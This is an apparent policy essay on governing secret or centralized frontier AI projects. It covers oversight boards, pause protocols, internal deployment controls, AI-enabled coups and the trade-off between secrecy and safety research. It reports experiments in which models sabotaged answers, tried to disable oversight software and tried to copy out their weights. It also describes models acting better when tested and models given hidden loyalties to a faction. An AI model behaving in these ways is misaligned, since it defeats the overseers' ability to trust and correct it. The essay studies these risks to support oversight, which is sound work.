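OpenAI has a mixed record of sharing its own logs. Eight days before OpenAI announced the initiative, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter complaining that the company had not yet released the relevant logs of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report later in August, but METR and Redwood had to point out gaps in the transcripts it gave them.

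Oversight bodies could accept the training and still protect themselves. They could test any tool by hiding known violations in a practice log and counting how many it finds, which would also give an estimate of *d* for the sampling formula. They could repeat some reviews with another company's model. Congress could also pay for the tools, so that inspectors don't have to accept them as gifts from a supplier or go without.

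### Intent and lawfulness

A complete, unaltered log would show that an analyst confirmed an alert two seconds after it appeared, but not whether he was careless, under orders to hurry, or already familiar with the vehicle from earlier footage. Zhao likewise treats what an approver understood or intended as something no record can show. The reviewer has to interview the analyst and his commander, who may disagree.

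The log can show that a lawyer approved the use of the model and that the commander received its false-alarm rate. Someone with legal authority still has to decide whether the strike was lawful, including whether the lawyer was right and whether a reasonable commander would have checked further before firing.

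## A joint government-industry project to build advanced AI

The launcher model is a military version of a commercial model, so researchers without clearances can still study a closely related model. They could not do this if government and industry built the underlying model together in secret. Several writers have proposed or analyzed such a project, usually one to build AGI, and they disagree mostly about who should control it.

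### When development itself is secret

Access to commercial models has let researchers document how those models misbehave. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some models put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the software overseeing them, or tried to copy what the test presented as their own weights to an outside server. Other researchers could repeat these experiments and debate what they meant. If a secret project reported that its model had passed the same tests, outsiders could not check the claim or help the project find flaws in the tests.

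Need-to-know rules also keep insiders from sharing safety information with each other. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The army had not told them what the material was for, and they did not know that water made it more dangerous. Richard Feynman had to come from Los Alamos to explain. An AI project could repeat this mistake if one team found that its model behaved better whenever it detected a test, but a team working on another version was not cleared to know.

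Secrecy could also give a few people a long head start. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their most capable systems for internal use, perhaps for as long as the systems are in use, partly because a system that speeds up AI research helps its owner stay ahead. Investors and rivals would probably notice something soon. But in a classified project, a handful of officials and executives could be using a system far better than anyone else's before Congress knew it existed.

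### How far to centralize

The mildest design keeps several competing companies and has the government work more closely with them. AI companies face attacks by foreign states that no single company can handle. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the government to share classified warnings with the companies, help vet their staff, and invest in protections that make no commercial sense for one firm.

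A national project would put development under government control. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the researcher Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept defense contracts. By taking most of the computing power, the government could stop rival training runs without nationalizing any company. She acknowledges that this use of the Act is contested.

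Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, and later absorb the remaining projects. Members would join partly to get advanced chips. In a narrower design, one closely monitored project would do only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Private companies would finish the models and sell them, so the project could not charge monopoly prices or lobby with its profits.

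The security argument for a single project is that it gives thieves fewer ways in. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, and a company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs but not a leading state. However, a rushed national project might employ as many people as several companies do now, and any of them could leak information. The government might also be able to protect two or three sites nearly as well as one.

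Centralization has mixed effects on racing. It would end the race among American companies, so a cautious company would no longer lose business to a careless one. Pooling the West's chips would probably also widen the lead over China, and Forethought points out that a country with a bigger lead can better afford to slow down later. But China might speed up in response, and bureaucracy might slow the project enough to lose the lead.

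Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate than one run by a company or a single state, because more governments would have a say in it. His case depends on frontier training becoming so expensive that only the richest companies and states can afford it. If developers find cheaper methods, the reason to pool resources weakens. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also favors a coalition of democracies, provided its governing arrangements are explicitly temporary. Without that condition, the first group to build AGI might acquire worldwide power under rules written for a research program.

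Concentration of power is the main objection to a single project. Forethought considers the overall case very unclear but tentatively opposes centralization for this reason. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) give a U.S. national project a low risk of misuse by outsiders but a high risk of war, loss of control of the AI, and lasting authoritarian rule. They consider today's lightly regulated private development less likely to lead to war or authoritarian rule, but more likely to lead to misuse. Their institute wants the world to build the means to halt frontier AI, so they were unlikely to favor a race. The ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested any of these designs. The allied version at least gives several governments a reason and a right to inspect the work.

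### The seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized project safer, and takes no position on whether one is wise. She based her answer on semi-structured interviews (prepared topics, but open-ended conversation) with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not name the experts, or say how many she interviewed or how many supported each idea, so the result is better read as a careful proposal than as a survey of expert opinion.

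Her first feature, information escalation, would get bad news from technical teams to leaders. Teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set multiple. Emergency reports would use a channel like CRITIC, the U.S. system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a review panel through a representative, so that their names stayed secret.

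The pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become good at manipulating people. Whoever asked for the pause would have about an hour to justify it in writing, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. She recognizes that a saboteur could misuse the power, but thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses limits the damage.

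Her third feature is an oversight board with much more power than the nuclear safety board, which can only make recommendations. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or forbid training at a new level of computing power and the use of a finished model for specified research. Its members, civilians with technical expertise, would need a supermajority for decisions that might be irreversible, such as deploying a new model inside the project, and a simple majority for minor ones. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two overlap.

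She proposes supporting the board with an internal audit team, perhaps led by a special inspector general, and a separate risk monitoring team. The monitors would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but not decide how to respond, since people who want to proceed tend to find the risk acceptable. A geopolitics division, also separate from the builders, would track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or a coup from within. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German progress had made them less cautious.

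The sixth feature is a project to develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to limit AI. The seventh is a plan for automated research, with a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project's work. If AI made research 30 times faster, human oversight might need at least 30 times as many hours, so a team of 20 reviewers might have to grow to at least 600. Hastings-Woodhouse does not propose a figure for the limit. The board would approve the plan, including how much authority AI systems may have.

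She writes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so under her plan the project would probably have to pause. A government that had centralized AI to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule the board the first time this happened.

### Models that never leave the company

Stix and colleagues want similar controls inside private companies for models that only the developer's staff use. An Internal Deployment Team would test each model for dangerous capabilities and scheming before staff began using it, then enforce limits on its use. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the team's report, decide whether to allow internal use, and specify who may use the model and for what purposes. Some staff might need security clearances for full access.

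Before using a model internally, the company would also write a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Staff with access and selected government agencies would read it. The public would get only an outline of the safeguards, out of concern that details would encourage racing. The company and the government would prepare emergency plans together.

The paper's plan centers on tests for scheming, the specialty of Apollo Research, where most of its authors work. The paper notes that internal deployment would need the same governance if companies merged with a government project. It also concedes that an outside board's strength depends on its authority, citing OpenAI, where a previous board's decisions did not last.

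### Coups and hidden loyalties

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only them. A project's leaders could also give a system a hidden loyalty to them, so that it passes its tests but later serves them against everyone else. Or a few people could gain power through exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

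The three researchers recommend countering exclusive access by sharing the most capable systems with several independent groups and buying AI for critical government functions from more than one supplier. They recommend auditing the systems for hidden loyalties. They also want enforced rules that AI must not help anyone seize power. Stix and colleagues suggest "coup evaluations" to test whether a model can and would assist in a coup, but leave the design to future research.

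Classification makes it hard to share access to the project's AI, since need-to-know rules are meant to keep access exclusive. But a secret project could still share its models across institutions. For example, GAO and the inspectors general could have the same model as the project's leaders, on computers those leaders do not control. They could then see what the model can do and use it to examine the project's records.

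Auditors checking a model for hidden loyalties need access to its training data and weights, because a well-hidden loyalty might appear only in response to a rare signal. The auditors would need clearances, and they should not report to the people whose loyalty is in question. Two teams that answered to different institutions would be harder to corrupt than one. Rules that forbid the model to help with a coup are much easier to publish, because a foreign spy could not learn how the model works from, for example, a rule against helping officials defy a court order.

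### Who controls the controls?

The two sets of proposals give different answers to the questions that would matter most in a classified project.

| Question | A centralized government project | A company's internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board? | The President, probably with the Senate's consent | The company, or the government once a model affects national security |
| Who gets access? | The board, on the same terms as on-site contractors | Selected staff, some with clearances, and the board |
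| Who can stop the work? | Any technical employee at first, and also the President; the board decides whether to resume | The board, by refusing or restricting internal use |
| Who outside the executive branch learns of a danger? | The board at once, and perhaps Congress through an inspector general's reports twice a year | The company's staff with access, and perhaps outside experts |

Presidential appointment is a weak safeguard if the board may have to stop the President. The board's binding powers make this worse, because the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling let the President dismiss members of agencies that exercise executive power, and a board that can forbid a training run seems to exercise such power. Congress could respond by barring acting members and any spending on a new training run without the board's recorded approval. If the President then dismissed the board, no new training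 run could be funded until the Senate confirmed a new one.

The executive branch also grants clearances. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit board members from organizations such as METR and Redwood Research. An administration that disliked a nominee could delay her clearance or decide that she had no need to know about a particular experiment. A statute could give board members access through their office, as members of Congress have, though a President might challenge it.

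An engineer can stop a training run only while she has access to the program, and a manager could revoke that access. The project should therefore keep her last warning open until the board has answered it, and the audit team should review every case in which an engineer is removed from the program after giving a warning.

Neither proposal sends urgent warnings directly to legislators. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, reports of dangerous capabilities go to the board, selected executive branch officials, and the audit and risk teams. Congress might hear months later. She models the emergency messages on the CRITIC system, which delivered each message to all its recipients at once, so adding the leaders of the responsible committees and a few cleared technical staff would be technically trivial. These added recipients should also hear of every new training run and every decision to resume one,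 because a group planning to misuse a model would have no reason to report an emergency.

### Preventing theft without hiding safety research

Some of this secrecy would be necessary. A RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help. Anyone who stole a project's training methods could save years of work. Even a safety report can help a rival if it reveals which abilities are now possible.

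But much of what safety researchers need differs from what a thief wants. Suppose a team discovers that its model hides an ability during tests. The team could reproduce the problem on an older public model, then publish the test that exposed it and the repair that worked, while withholding the new model's weights, scores and training methods. Outsiders could try to break the repair. Rival countries could also use it, which would benefit everyone if the danger is an AI system that nobody controls.

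Hastings-Woodhouse would similarly put her verification project outside the core AGI project, perhaps in a national laboratory, with looser clearance rules and foreign partners. The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions while each kept its weapon designs secret.

Some research will fall on both sides of the division. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is good for safety but also makes the model more useful to an army. Reviewers from outside the project could decide these cases, and the research would be published after, say, 60 days unless an official identified the harm publication would cause.

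### Does any present program come close?

No publicly known U.S. program resembles the centralized project in these proposals. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission leaves the companies in control of their frontier development and free to train their own models. The Pentagon's reported plan for training models on classified data is closer in one respect, because part of the training would be secret. But the companies would still build the underlying models and compete with one another.

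A joint project could be kept secret, but this would be hard if it needed a new data center. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people. A new site on that scale would be visible in satellite images and to electricity companies. An agreement to use a company's existing data center would be easier to hide, since the building would look the same from outside.
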